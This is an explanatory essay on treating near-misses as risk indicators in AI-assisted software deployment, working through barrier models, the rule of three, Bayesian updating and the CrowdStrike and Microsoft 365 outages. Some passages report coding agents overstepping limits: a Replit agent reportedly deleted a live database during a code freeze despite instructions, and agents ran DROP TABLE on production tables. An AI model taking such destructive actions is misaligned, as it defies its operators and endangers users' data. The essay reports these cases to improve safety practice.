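# Incidents and near-misses as leading indicators of risk in AI-assisted software deployment

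## What counts as a near-miss when AI helps to write and deploy software?

A near-miss is an event that could have become an accident but did no harm, either because something stopped it or because the people involved were lucky. Airlines, nuclear regulators and hospitals collect near-miss reports to learn how accidents happen before they have one. Serious accidents are rare, so they give an organisation little to study. Near-misses are usually more common, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the record of a US workshop on warning signs in the aerospace, aviation, chemical, health care and nuclear industries.

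The same reasoning may apply to AI-assisted changes, which are changes to software, its settings or its data that an AI tool wrote, advised on or carried out. Companies now deploy many such changes. Most cause no visible trouble, but occasionally one comes close to destroying something. How much a team should learn from that event depends on what prevented the damage, so it helps to know the steps a change goes through.

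### From request to live service

Suppose an online shop's customers ask for a way to save a second delivery address. A developer writes new code and an instruction that adds a column to a table in the shop's database of customers and orders. The developer works in a copy of the system, separate from the live one, which engineers call production. This separation is a barrier, meaning anything that can stop a faulty change from doing harm. As long as the developer's tools have no password for production, a mistake at this stage can damage only the copy.

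A colleague then compares the new lines with the old ones and approves the change or sends it back. Automated tests run the altered software and compare what it does with what the developers expect. Many teams run these tests both before and after the review. Both barriers have gaps, because a reviewer may skim the change and the developers may not have written a test that would catch a particular fault.

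Once the change has passed, the team releases it, often in stages. A staged release, also called a canary release, sends the change to a small share of servers or users first. This limits a fault's blast radius, which is how much of a system or how many users it can affect, but doesn't remove the fault. Meanwhile, monitoring software tracks errors, delays and perhaps completed orders, and alerts an engineer when the numbers look wrong. The engineer can then revert the change, which puts the old version back, but this helps only if somebody notices the problem.

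This route works poorly for database changes. The shop's servers probably all share one database, so an instruction that deletes a table affects every customer at once, even if only one server in a hundred is running the new code. Reverting the code doesn't restore the deleted data. A backup can, but last night's backup will lack this morning's orders. Nearly all the protection against a bad database change therefore has to come before release.

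The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that, in this model, an accident results from several failures in combination. This matters for software because an earlier barrier can stay broken for months without anyone noticing if a later one keeps stopping the faults it lets through.

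### What the AI tool is allowed to do

In its most limited role, an AI tool proposes the next few lines of code as the developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects them. Every barrier on the route to deployment stays in place except an informal one, the developer's own thinking through of each line. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites experiments in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and in which explanations did not reliably prevent this.

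A coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands over many steps with little human input, can take the request for a second delivery address and return a finished change across a dozen files. No human author has thought about the code, and the reviewer may be the first person to read it. If the reviewer approves it unread, or the team hands the review to another AI tool, nobody reads it. If the agent also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding of the request can affect both the code and the test that should have exposed it. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight" when reviewers are formally present but lack the time, evidence or authority to judge. The team can still release the change in stages, monitor it and revert it.

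When an agent acts directly on a live system, no colleague reviews the change first, and there is no test run or staged release. With a production password, the agent can delete files, alter settings or run database commands, and each command takes effect immediately. The remaining safeguards are any limits on the agent's permissions, any prompts that make a person confirm a command, and, afterwards, monitoring and backups. Kasneci and Kasneci describe this as a shift from wrong information to harmful action. They recommend that teams let the model propose actions but require something outside the model to authorise them.

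A written instruction to an agent is a much weaker safeguard than a permission limit. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that it did so despite repeated instructions to make no changes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 events involving AI agents, of which 67 involved coding agents, the largest group. Seventy-two of the 199 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, mostly through the agents' own decisions rather than the actions of an attacker. The hazards were mundane, such as a file path that led to production.

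The same product can work in all three ways, sometimes on the same day. The access a team gives it determines which barriers apply.

### Incident, near-miss, precursor

An incident is an event in which a change or an action harmed users, data or the service. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that published definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm that almost happened also counts. Limiting "incident" to actual harm keeps it distinct from "near-miss", which covers events that almost caused harm.

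The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), an appendix to the workshop volume, defines a near-miss as an almost complete progression of events that would have ended in an accident if one other event had occurred. The events that did occur are precursors. A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to a serious failure, and another chapter of the volume describes it as having "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of something worse. A production password stored on a developer's laptop is a precursor for as long as it stays there, whereas a near-miss happens at a particular moment.

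The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls an event a precursor only if it exceeds a set severity. A rule of this type might require the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two. Others define precursors much more broadly. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that a strict threshold can exclude a dangerous event that nobody anticipated, and that a loose one can overwhelm staff with false alarms. It added that a precise definition may be impossible for a new technology that lacks quantitative risk analyses. Coding agents are surely in that position, which is a reason to start with a loose threshold and accept some false alarms.

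A latent defect is a fault in the live system that does harm only under certain conditions. A date calculation that goes wrong on 29 February can sit in a payroll system for three years without doing any harm. (Reason's "latent failures" are broader and include poor management decisions.) A clean change is therefore only one after which nobody noticed a problem, and it may still contain a latent defect.

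Safety specialists also distinguish lagging indicators, such as injury rates and outage counts, which measure harm after it happens, from leading indicators, which change before serious failures occur. OSHA's *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), a guide from the US workplace-safety agency, gives the example of trucks that failed to stop and injured workers, who then recalled that the brakes had been squeaking. For a software team, the share of database changes that only their author has read might provide a similar warning.

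Researchers disagree about whether near-miss counts are leading indicators. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, finds the distinction between lead and lag indicators "rather more problematic" than its frequent use suggests. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator*, a paper on industrial process safety, goes further and treats a near-miss as an unwanted outcome in itself, a barrier failure that the comfortable label makes easy to dismiss. This objection holds for the barrier that failed, because a near-miss comes after that failure and is therefore a lagging measure of it. But the near-miss could still come before an accident, and only data can settle whether changes in near-miss counts precede accidents.

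### Stopped by a barrier or stopped by luck

Near-misses that look alike in a log can reveal very different things about a team's defences. Suppose a change would delete a table in use, and a test that runs on every database change rejects it. The process worked as intended. If the same change passes every check and fails only because the database happens to be restarting, nothing is lost either, but the team has learned that it has no defence against such a change.

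Aviation has a scale for near-collisions that partly separates luck from skill. In the UK Airprox Board's *UKAB Findings on Contributory Factors and Risk* (2019), guidelines for the panel that assesses these events, the most serious category covers cases where the aircraft avoided a collision because "providence played a major part in events". The pilots never saw each other, or saw each other too late to do much. An event is one category lower if a pilot takes emergency action at the last minute, and lower again if a pilot sees the other aircraft early and steers away in good time. The UK Airprox Board's *Terms of Reference and Guidance for Members, Advisors and Observers* (2025) keep the same risk categories. The third category also covers "fortuitous circumstances", so the scale does not fully separate luck from skill, because the board rates how close an event came to a collision.

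Medicine has drawn the line more directly. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018) separates errors that ran their full course without hurting the patient from errors that did no harm because somebody intervened. In its example of an intervention, a receptionist issued a prescription for two tablets a day instead of one, and a pharmacist who had served the patient before noticed the error. A pharmacist who didn't know the patient might have handed over the tablets.

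When a person catches a fault before it does harm, the catch can be partly luck, depending on how reliably the same fault would be caught again. A compulsory automated test that targets the fault will stop it almost every time. A compulsory review by a hurried colleague might stop it half the time, and a colleague who glances at a file out of curiosity will stop it only when they happen to look. Most real catches fall somewhere between these extremes. The team mainly learns that faults are arriving if the catch was reliable, and that a barrier is missing if it was mostly luck.

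### Two deleted tables

Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe a case that is hard to classify under these definitions. Three developers on one team had switched off the setting that made their coding agents ask before running each command, because the questions interrupted work. The agents' environments also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran DROP TABLE, the command that deletes a database table and its contents, on live systems.

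Both tables were scratch copies that the developer had made shortly before and meant to rebuild. A review of the agents' settings, session records and database logs found that the deletions were authorised and matched the intended work, and that no production data had been lost. The organisation therefore did not class the deletions as a security incident under its own criteria. But the set-up had no way to distinguish a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran, so an agent with the same access on a different task could have destroyed real data.

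The authors work for Bluebear Security, a company that develops security technology for coding agents, and the underlying records are confidential. They offer the story as an illustration, which is enough for it to serve as a test, and make no claim about how common such cases are.

Nobody was harmed, so the deletions were not incidents. They were not near-misses either, because the agents deleted what the developer wanted deleted, and there was no fault that had to be stopped before it did harm. Deleting a different table would have been disastrous, but if that made a correct deletion a near-miss, every driver who passes a pedestrian would have had one. The UK Airprox Board guards against this reasoning by telling its members to stick to what did happen, with "no room for speculation" about what might have followed if something else had also gone wrong.

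That rule suits the rating of a single event, but applied to the whole situation it would leave out the most important fact, which is the agents' access. They ran without approval and could reach production and delete data there with no independent check. That access was a precursor that existed before the first deletion and remained after the second. Salomon and colleagues similarly argue that a log of commands misses the period during which the danger existed. To remove the danger, they would make production access read-only by default, grant more for a limited time when a task needs it, and require separate authorisation before any change to the structure of a live database.

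The case would have been a near-miss if an agent had targeted the customer table by mistake and the command had failed. Near-misses like this seldom become public. The registry of Kumar and colleagues includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. The registry collects public disclosures, and people have little reason to disclose a mistake that hurt nobody, so that proportion cannot be the rate at which agents' mistakes cause harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near-misses in AI like those that older high-risk industries run.

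### An invented example: change 401

Real cases lack details, so an invented one is useful for working through the arguments. In this example, a team ships 400 AI-assisted changes to a live service, and all are clean, meaning that nobody notices a problem afterward. 390 are routine, such as new wording on a page or a small fix to a calculation. The other 10 alter the structure of the live database.

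Change 401, another database change, would have deleted a table that the service was still using. A reviewer happened to open the file, saw the deletion and stopped the release. The team's process did not require anyone to open that file, and the remaining checks would have let the change through.

This was a near-miss rather than an incident because no user lost anything, but a faulty change was on its way to production and one more event, the reviewer opening a different file, would have let it through. It belongs near the luck end of the scale, even though a reviewer stopped it and review is a barrier. If the change had gone out, a staged release would not have contained the damage and a revert would not have restored the table.

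The team had made 400 clean changes before this one, but only 10 of them involved the structure of the database. How much reassurance the other 390 should provide is a statistical question.

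## What does a long run of clean changes before a near-miss prove?

To judge its risk after the near-miss, the team in the example needs to know how often dangerous changes turn up and how often the barriers would let one through. A dangerous change is one that would do serious harm if nothing stopped it. The 400 clean changes are evidence about the first rate, though weaker evidence than they seem.

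The figures below assume that every change has the same probability p of being dangerous, regardless of the changes before it, and that the team would have noticed every dangerous one. Neither assumption is quite true, because changes resemble one another and faults can stay hidden. Both problems probably make a clean run weaker evidence of safety than the figures suggest.

### What 400 clean changes rule out

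If p were 1%, each change would have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance of 400 clean changes in a row would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. A run that unlikely suggests that p is lower. If p were 0.5%, the same run would have a chance of about 13%, which is no great surprise. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the team looks for the value of p that satisfies

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 400 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/400, or 0.75%. The same steps give 3/n for any number of trials n, so the result is called the rule of three. It is a 95% upper bound, meaning that at any higher rate, a run this clean would happen less than 5% of the time.

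So the 400 clean changes rule out only rates of dangerous changes above about 0.75%, or one in 133. At that rate, a team that ships 200 changes a week would ship about three dangerous ones every two weeks.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. They advised using it for more than 30 cases, because the approximation is poor below that. The rule also applies to AI tools. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated written requirements into a formal modelling language, and a checker sent faulty versions back for repair. All 604 cases eventually passed, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.5%. Only 309 passed at the first attempt, so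 the final result reflects the model and the checker together.

The rule also shows why counting clean runs cannot support very strong claims. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it would take about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails at most once in a billion runs.

### What the near-miss adds

After one event in 401 changes, the upper bound is the rate at which 401 changes would produce no more than one event only 5% of the time:

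(1 − p)⁴⁰¹ + 401 × p × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no events, and the second is the chance of exactly one. Solving for the rate gives an upper bound of about 1.2%, up from 0.75%. The near-miss also creates a lower bound. Before it, the true rate could have been zero, but a rate below about one in 7,800 would have had less than a 5% chance of producing an event in 401 changes. The record is therefore consistent with a rate anywhere from one dangerous change in 7,800 to one in 85.

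The 1.2% figure assumes that the team chose the number 401 in advance. If the team had planned to count until its first near-miss, the right calculation would use the probability of waiting at least 401 changes. Setting that probability to 5% again gives (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05 and a bound of 0.75%. The same record gives two different bounds, depending on what the team intended. Bayesian statistics avoids this dependence but requires a starting opinion about p.

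### Updating a starting opinion

A Bayesian calculation begins with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible rate is before the data come in. The data then shift weight towards the rates that would have made them likely. The usual choice of prior here is a beta distribution with two settings, a and b, which act like an imaginary earlier record of a events in a + b changes. After r real events in n real changes, the expected rate is

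(a + r) / (a + b + n)

The uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, has a = 1 and b = 1. After 400 clean changes, the expected rate is 1/402, or 0.25%. After the near-miss it is 2/403, or 0.50%, so one event roughly doubles it. The chance that none of the next week's 200 changes is dangerous falls from 67% to 45%.

The doubling comes largely from the prior. The one event on top of the fraction before the near-miss was imaginary, and the near-miss added a real one. Other starting opinions give very different jumps:

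| Starting opinion | Expected rate after 400 clean changes | After the near-miss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.25% | 0.50% | 2 times |
| Jeffreys, another standard "neutral" prior (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 0.12% | 0.37% | 3 times |
| Rate probably tiny, but very unsure (a = 0.1, b = 99.9) | 0.02% | 0.22% | 11 times |
| Earlier record of 10 near-misses in 2,000 similar changes (a = 10, b = 1,990) | 0.42% | 0.46% | 1.1 times |

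A near-miss should change a team's view of its process a great deal if the team believed the process was almost perfect, but only a little if it already had a long record of near-misses.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no prior is neutral when the data contain no events. The uniform prior gives even odds that the rate exceeds 50%, which nobody would believe of a working deployment process. They prefer a prior that openly states what is already known, and they show that a deliberately pessimistic one can backfire. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the programme's doctors had cautiously used the rule of three to estimate the false-alarm rate, the high rate would have made the illness look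 less likely. They would have put the chance that the baby had the disorder at 1.8%, whereas an estimate based on what experts knew about the test gave 5.3%.

Software teams can make the same mistake. If an automated check raises its first alarm after thousands of changes, a team that assumes a high false-alarm rate "to be safe" will be more likely to approve the flagged change.

### Splitting the record by kind of change

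All the figures so far combine every kind of change, so adding a sentence to a help page counts as evidence about whether deleting a database table is safe. Only 11 of the changes were to the database, and one of those was the near-miss, a rate of about 9%.

The ten clean database changes before the near-miss were almost no evidence that such changes were safe. The rule of three is inaccurate with so few trials, but the exact equation, (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, gives an upper bound of 26%, so before change 401 the team could not have ruled out that one database change in four was dangerous. With the near-miss included, the database record is consistent with any rate from about 0.5% to 36%. The 390 routine changes rule out rates above about 0.77% for routine work.

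The split also affects predictions, because the overall rate is an average of the rates for each kind of change, weighted by each kind's share of the work. Database changes made up under 3% of this team's work. If a big migration raised their share to 20% and their rate stayed at 9%, the overall rate would rise from 0.25% to about 1.8%, even though the tool was no worse than before.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated failure rates for language models that read hazard statements from pages about chemicals. The weakest of their three models made no errors in 20 runs on substances with one hazard statement, but failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. Their method uses results from other kinds of task to inform the estimate for a kind with little data, so this model's failures on the harder pages also raised the estimated upper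 limit of its failure rate on the easy ones. Similarly, a software team could treat a dangerous database change as weak evidence that the tool misunderstands the system in general, and so as a small reason to check routine changes more carefully.

Their experiment also shows the risk of counting near-copies as separate trials. It used only nine substances, with ten runs each. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the upper end of the best model's estimated failure rate rose from under 4% to about 34%. If 300 of the team's routine changes were variations on one text edit, they should count as far fewer than 300 trials.

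Splitting the changes into groups after the event can mislead, however. The team could also have sorted them by author, programming language or day of the week, and any near-miss will make some small group look alarming. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction has to cover every category being watched, including those where events did occur. For M categories, the simple bound becomes ln(M/0.05)/n. If the team had watched for ten types of serious fault and seen none in 400 changes, the bound on each would be 1.3% instead of 0.75%.

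This objection applies less to the database split than it would to a split by weekday. The team could have known before change 401 that database changes are unusually hard to contain or undo. If all changes had been equally risky, the near-miss would have had only a 2.7% chance of falling among the 11 database changes. That figure would be weak evidence of a real difference in risk if somebody had searched for the most striking group, but it is stronger here because there was an obvious reason to expect database changes to differ.

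### From near-misses to harm

A dangerous change does harm only if the barriers fail to stop it, so

harm rate = rate of dangerous changes × chance that the barriers fail

Suppose one change in 400 is dangerous and the barriers miss 10% of dangerous changes. Then one change in 4,000 causes a serious failure. At 200 changes a week, the team would have one such failure every 20 weeks on average, but the timing would vary. The chance of at least one failure in any given 20 weeks is about 63%.

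The 10% is a guess, and the answer depends on it completely. The table gives the average time between serious failures at 200 changes a week, using the observed rate and the two bounds from the full record.

| Rate of dangerous changes | Barriers fail 1% of the time | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7,800 | 75 years | 7.5 years | 18 months |
| 1 in 400 | 200 weeks | 20 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 1 in 85 | 42 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 days |

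Each corner of the table combines two extreme values, so it is less likely than either value alone. As *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, multiplying one pessimistic bound by another produces a result more pessimistic than the stated 5%. But even the middle row ranges from four weeks to nearly four years.

The near-miss is weak evidence of how often the barriers fail. They stopped the one dangerous change known to have reached them, but one success in one attempt rules out only failure chances above 95%. The catch depended on a reviewer happening to open the file, which is more useful to know. If reviewers open such files about half the time, the 50% column applies.

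In that case the observed rate underestimates how often dangerous changes occur, because near-misses include only the ones somebody caught. Barriers that miss 10% of dangerous changes allow one serious failure for every nine near-misses, and barriers that miss half allow one for every near-miss. A team that has had a single near-miss may therefore have been lucky so far.

Data on the second number are scarce in other fields too. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) separates the chance that an underwater robot enters an unsafe state from the chance that this state leads to a catastrophe. Operators can collect plenty of data on the first but little on the second, because catastrophes are rare and engineers normally redesign the robot after one, which makes the observation obsolete.

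The formula also shows why a falling near-miss count can mislead. Suppose a better model halves the rate of dangerous changes to one in 800, but reviewers come to trust it and miss 20% of them instead of 10%. Serious failures are as frequent as before, at one in 4,000 changes, but near-misses fall by more than half. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) raises this problem for self-driving cars, where companies report how often a human driver takes over. As the software improves, drivers may become less attentive or trust it too much. Zhao and colleagues consider takeovers valuable for finding flaws but reject the takeover rate as a measure of safety. Nuclear regulators deal with the missing number by modelling each barrier, which requires far more knowledge of the system than most software teams have.

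### Does the old record count after a fix?

After the near-miss, the team adds a mandatory test that rejects any change that deletes a table in use. It might then want to restart its count from zero, reasoning that the process is new. This sounds strict because it gives up credit for 400 clean changes.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines the same proposal for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was 99% confidence that the software would fail at most once per 1,000 demands, which takes about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. If the software failed during the test, engineers would have to fix the fault and, under the proposal, repeat the same test from the beginning.

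Littlewood and Wright found that starting the test over after a failure is sometimes more lenient than keeping the record, because it discards the failure along with the successes. Their alternative keeps the full record and assumes that the fix made no difference to reliability. With a uniform prior, the test requires 4,602 demands in total if there is no failure and 6,635 if there is one, whenever it occurs. A failure on demand 1,000 therefore leaves 5,635 more clean demands to complete, about 1,000 more than a fresh start would require, while a failure on the last demand of the original test leaves 2,033.

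To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one change in 1,000 is dangerous, the software team needs about 3,000 changes with no event, or about 4,700 with one. The team was about 2,600 clean changes short before the near-miss and is now about 4,300 short, which is 22 weeks of work. Starting again from zero would take only 15 weeks. It would have been the stricter option only if the near-miss had come after more than about 1,750 changes.

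Littlewood and Wright assume that the fix achieved nothing because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the total risk, and a single fault's share can be very small. They concede that their model can still be too optimistic, because a bad fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. The assumption fits the software team rather well, because the new test doesn't stop the AI tool from writing dangerous changes. It lowers the chance that one gets through, which is the other part of the harm formula. A table deletion that the test rejects still counts as a dangerous change.

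Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, based on the chance that the software will survive a stated number of future demands. One version requires about 99% confidence that it will survive the next 46, and a single failure raises the total number of test demands required from 4,602 to 9,229. The next test is then longer than the original, even if the failure came at the very end.

These targets are impractical for database changes alone, because the team makes five or six a week and 4,700 would take more than 16 years. The team could support a weaker claim sooner. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing AI control policies, requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. By that standard, the team needs 66 more clean database changes, which would take about 12 weeks. That would show only that fewer than one in 20 is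 dangerous, so the team would still depend on its barriers.

### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

A full prior requires an opinion about every possible rate, which few people have. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

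Suppose the team held that belief before its first change, and also believed that no process could achieve a rate below one in 100,000. It wants to claim that its own rate is below one in 1,000. The theorem of Zhao, Salako and colleagues gives 93% as the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs after 400 clean changes. After the near-miss, the lowest is 9%.

The collapse is so large because the method uses the worst possible pair of explanations. If the process is good, the method assumes it is as good as possible, which gives one event in 401 changes a chance of only 0.4%. If the process is bad, the method assumes a rate of one in 401, which makes the record as likely as it can be, at 37%. The bad explanation fits about 92 times better, which outweighs the original odds of nine to one in favour of the good one.

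Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, applied worst-case priors to Littlewood and Wright's stricter rule. In one example, this raised the number of demands required from 4,602 to about 47,000 with no failures, and from 9,229 to about 52,000 with one failure. A failure also rules out the possibility that the software has no faults, which can account for much of the confidence in it while the record is clean.

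Even under worst-case reasoning, good evidence from other sources can shorten the clean run needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Under worst-case reasoning, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than people needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. The software team might get similar evidence from a permission limit that makes deleting a live table impossible, and testing that limit once could justify more confidence than hundreds of clean changes.

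The same calculations are also relevant when a supplier updates the model behind a coding tool. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the miles driven by the old version count in full. At 99% certainty the cars need another 19 million miles, and at 80% they need 170 million, more than the original version needed from scratch. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit for self-driving cars that move to new conditions. With 200 clean trials in the new conditions, adding 1,000 from the old ones raised confidence from 84% to about 90%, and the benefit was levelling off.

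A team can start with a limited safety claim and extend it as evidence accumulates. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that before its first flight, a new aircraft type needs enough confidence in its safety for the first six months with a small fleet, not proof of safety for its whole service life. Those months then provide evidence for the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that formalises this "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars. A coding agent could likewise begin with changes that are easy to undo.

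Winkler and colleagues would object to building pessimism into the inputs, and for everyday choices they seem right. A team deciding how many hours to spend on review needs its best estimate of the risk, and using a worst case would distort the comparison. The worst case deserves more weight when deciding whether to let an agent delete production data unsupervised, because a wrong decision may be impossible to undo.

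### Two opposite mistakes

At 200 changes a week, a rate of one dangerous change in 401 means about one every two weeks. Whether that is tolerable depends on how reliable the barriers are, which nobody has measured. The rate might look good to a manager, mostly because it includes 390 changes that could not have deleted a table, but among the changes that could, it is one in 11.

One near-miss is too few to show that the AI tool is unsafe. Even if only one change in 10,000 were dangerous, about one team in 25 would see a dangerous change within its first 401. The team's developers may also have written equally dangerous database changes by hand. The record doesn't count those, so nobody can tell whether the tool increased or reduced the risk.

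The near-miss alone shows that the process has a gap, because a change that would have deleted a live table passed every compulsory check. The team can close that gap this week, even though estimating how often dangerous changes arrive may take thousands more changes.

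## How can a fault stay hidden through many successful changes?

A successful change is evidence of safety only if it could have exposed a fault. The calculations for the team with 401 changes assumed that every change could. But real systems contain code that nobody has run and weaknesses that cause harm only when several conditions occur together. A team can ship hundreds of successful changes without running that code or meeting those conditions. Two large outages show how this happens. Neither company blamed an AI tool, so the cases illustrate a problem with software in general.

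### A field that nobody had used

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. Between full software releases, the company sends Falcon small files of detection rules. On 19 July 2024, one of these files sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

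CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount five months earlier. In February the company had added a type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. Its definition listed 21 fields to check, but the code that applied the rules supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, because Falcon then did not need to look up the missing value. This was true of every rule before 19 July, both in the 12 automated test cases and in the first several live files of this type, which shipped without trouble. A validation program approved the 19 July file because it compared the rules with the definition, which specified 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list in memory and Windows crashed.

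The earlier files therefore provided no evidence about field 21. The rule of three counts only trials in which the fault could have appeared, and there were none. Similarly, if the ten clean database changes in the invented example all added columns, the team's record contains no trial of a deletion before change 401.

More clean releases of the same kind would never have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike has since written automated tests that put a real criterion in every field, so that each field gets used before release. It also introduced staged releases for these files, which would have helped a great deal on 19 July because the first computers to receive the file would have crashed almost at once.

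### Three ordinary conditions at once

The defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 went through a staged release without anyone noticing a problem. In July, Microsoft had updated its network gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to services such as email, to fix an earlier problem. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on a copy of Microsoft's preliminary report, describes how the update spread worldwide over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without causing trouble.

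The update contained a latent defect that caused lock contention. A lock lets only one process at a time use a shared resource, and contention arises when many processes queue for the same lock. Under enough load, the queue exhausted the server's processor and memory. Microsoft had load-tested the update, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores, the parts of a processor that work in parallel. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores.

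About 15 hours before the outage, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, ran into a problem and switched to the gateway that also carries Exchange Online, the email system. The switch was normal, but it added load, and isolated servers began to fail in some regions. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before, while Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. Then North American traffic reached its peak. Microsoft considers the combination of these three conditions within normal limits, and harmless without the defect.

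When a server stopped responding, the network sent its traffic to a working server with the same defect. If total traffic stays constant and the remaining servers share it equally, losing 14% of the servers increases the load on each remaining one by 16%, and losing 80% makes it five times as large. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding. Information Age reports that the gaps between regional groups of servers failed to contain the collapse because of a separate issue.

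The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day (365Fanatic, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, 2026) and affected millions of accounts. Some emails to long-inactive consumer mailboxes bounced, and a feature that removes malicious emails after delivery ran late (Slashdot, *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures*, 2026).

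Microsoft's statement of 13 November, which appears in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*, said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". At that point, the company traced the problem to a "network capacity upgrade" and had not yet published either report.

Some invented figures show why three months without an outage proved so little. Suppose capacity is low on one day in 20, Teams switches gateways on one day in 30, the two events are independent, and traffic peaks every day. The dangerous combination then occurs on one day in 600, on average. Even if the defect always causes an outage under that combination, there is an 85% chance of no outage in the first 100 days. Over three years, the chance of at least one outage is 84%. In those first 100 days, engineers would see about five days of low capacity and three gateway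 switches, all harmless, and might reasonably conclude that the system copes with both. The risk would be higher if the two events were linked, for instance if maintenance both reduced capacity and triggered a switch.

The isolated server failures were a precursor, but they came at most 15 hours before the outage. If the missing capacity had returned sooner, the day might have ended with only a few failed servers. That near-miss would have been a chance to find a defect already running worldwide.

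### Why the usual revert could not help

According to Constantin, Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, wrote that the company's normal tools were "unable to quickly revert the change" because the bug was several months old. Those tools included rollback, releases to selected groups, and feature flags, which turn a piece of code on or off without a new release. They work best on a recent change, when the previous version is still available and engineers know what they just changed. After three months, later updates probably depend on the new version.

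Three hours passed before the engineers established that the extra load came from missing servers, not from a rise in traffic. Restarting servers didn't help, because the waiting requests overwhelmed them again. The engineers then wrote a new update that restored the old code path and applied it to groups of servers. Developing and deploying it took roughly 15 hours, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026).

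A revert is most useful just after release, when the team has the least evidence about the change, and becomes less useful the longer the change runs without a problem. For a team that ships 200 changes a week, a defect that stays dormant for 15 weeks will have 3,000 later changes on top of it.

### The same mistake in many changes

Spare servers protect a service against faults that strike one machine at a time, but they gave Microsoft little protection because they all ran the same code. An AI coding tool might create a similar weakness across changes. If a model has wrongly learned that a certain command only previews a deletion, it may repeat the error wherever that command seems useful. This is an inference from one model writing all the changes, and the figures that follow are invented to show its consequences.

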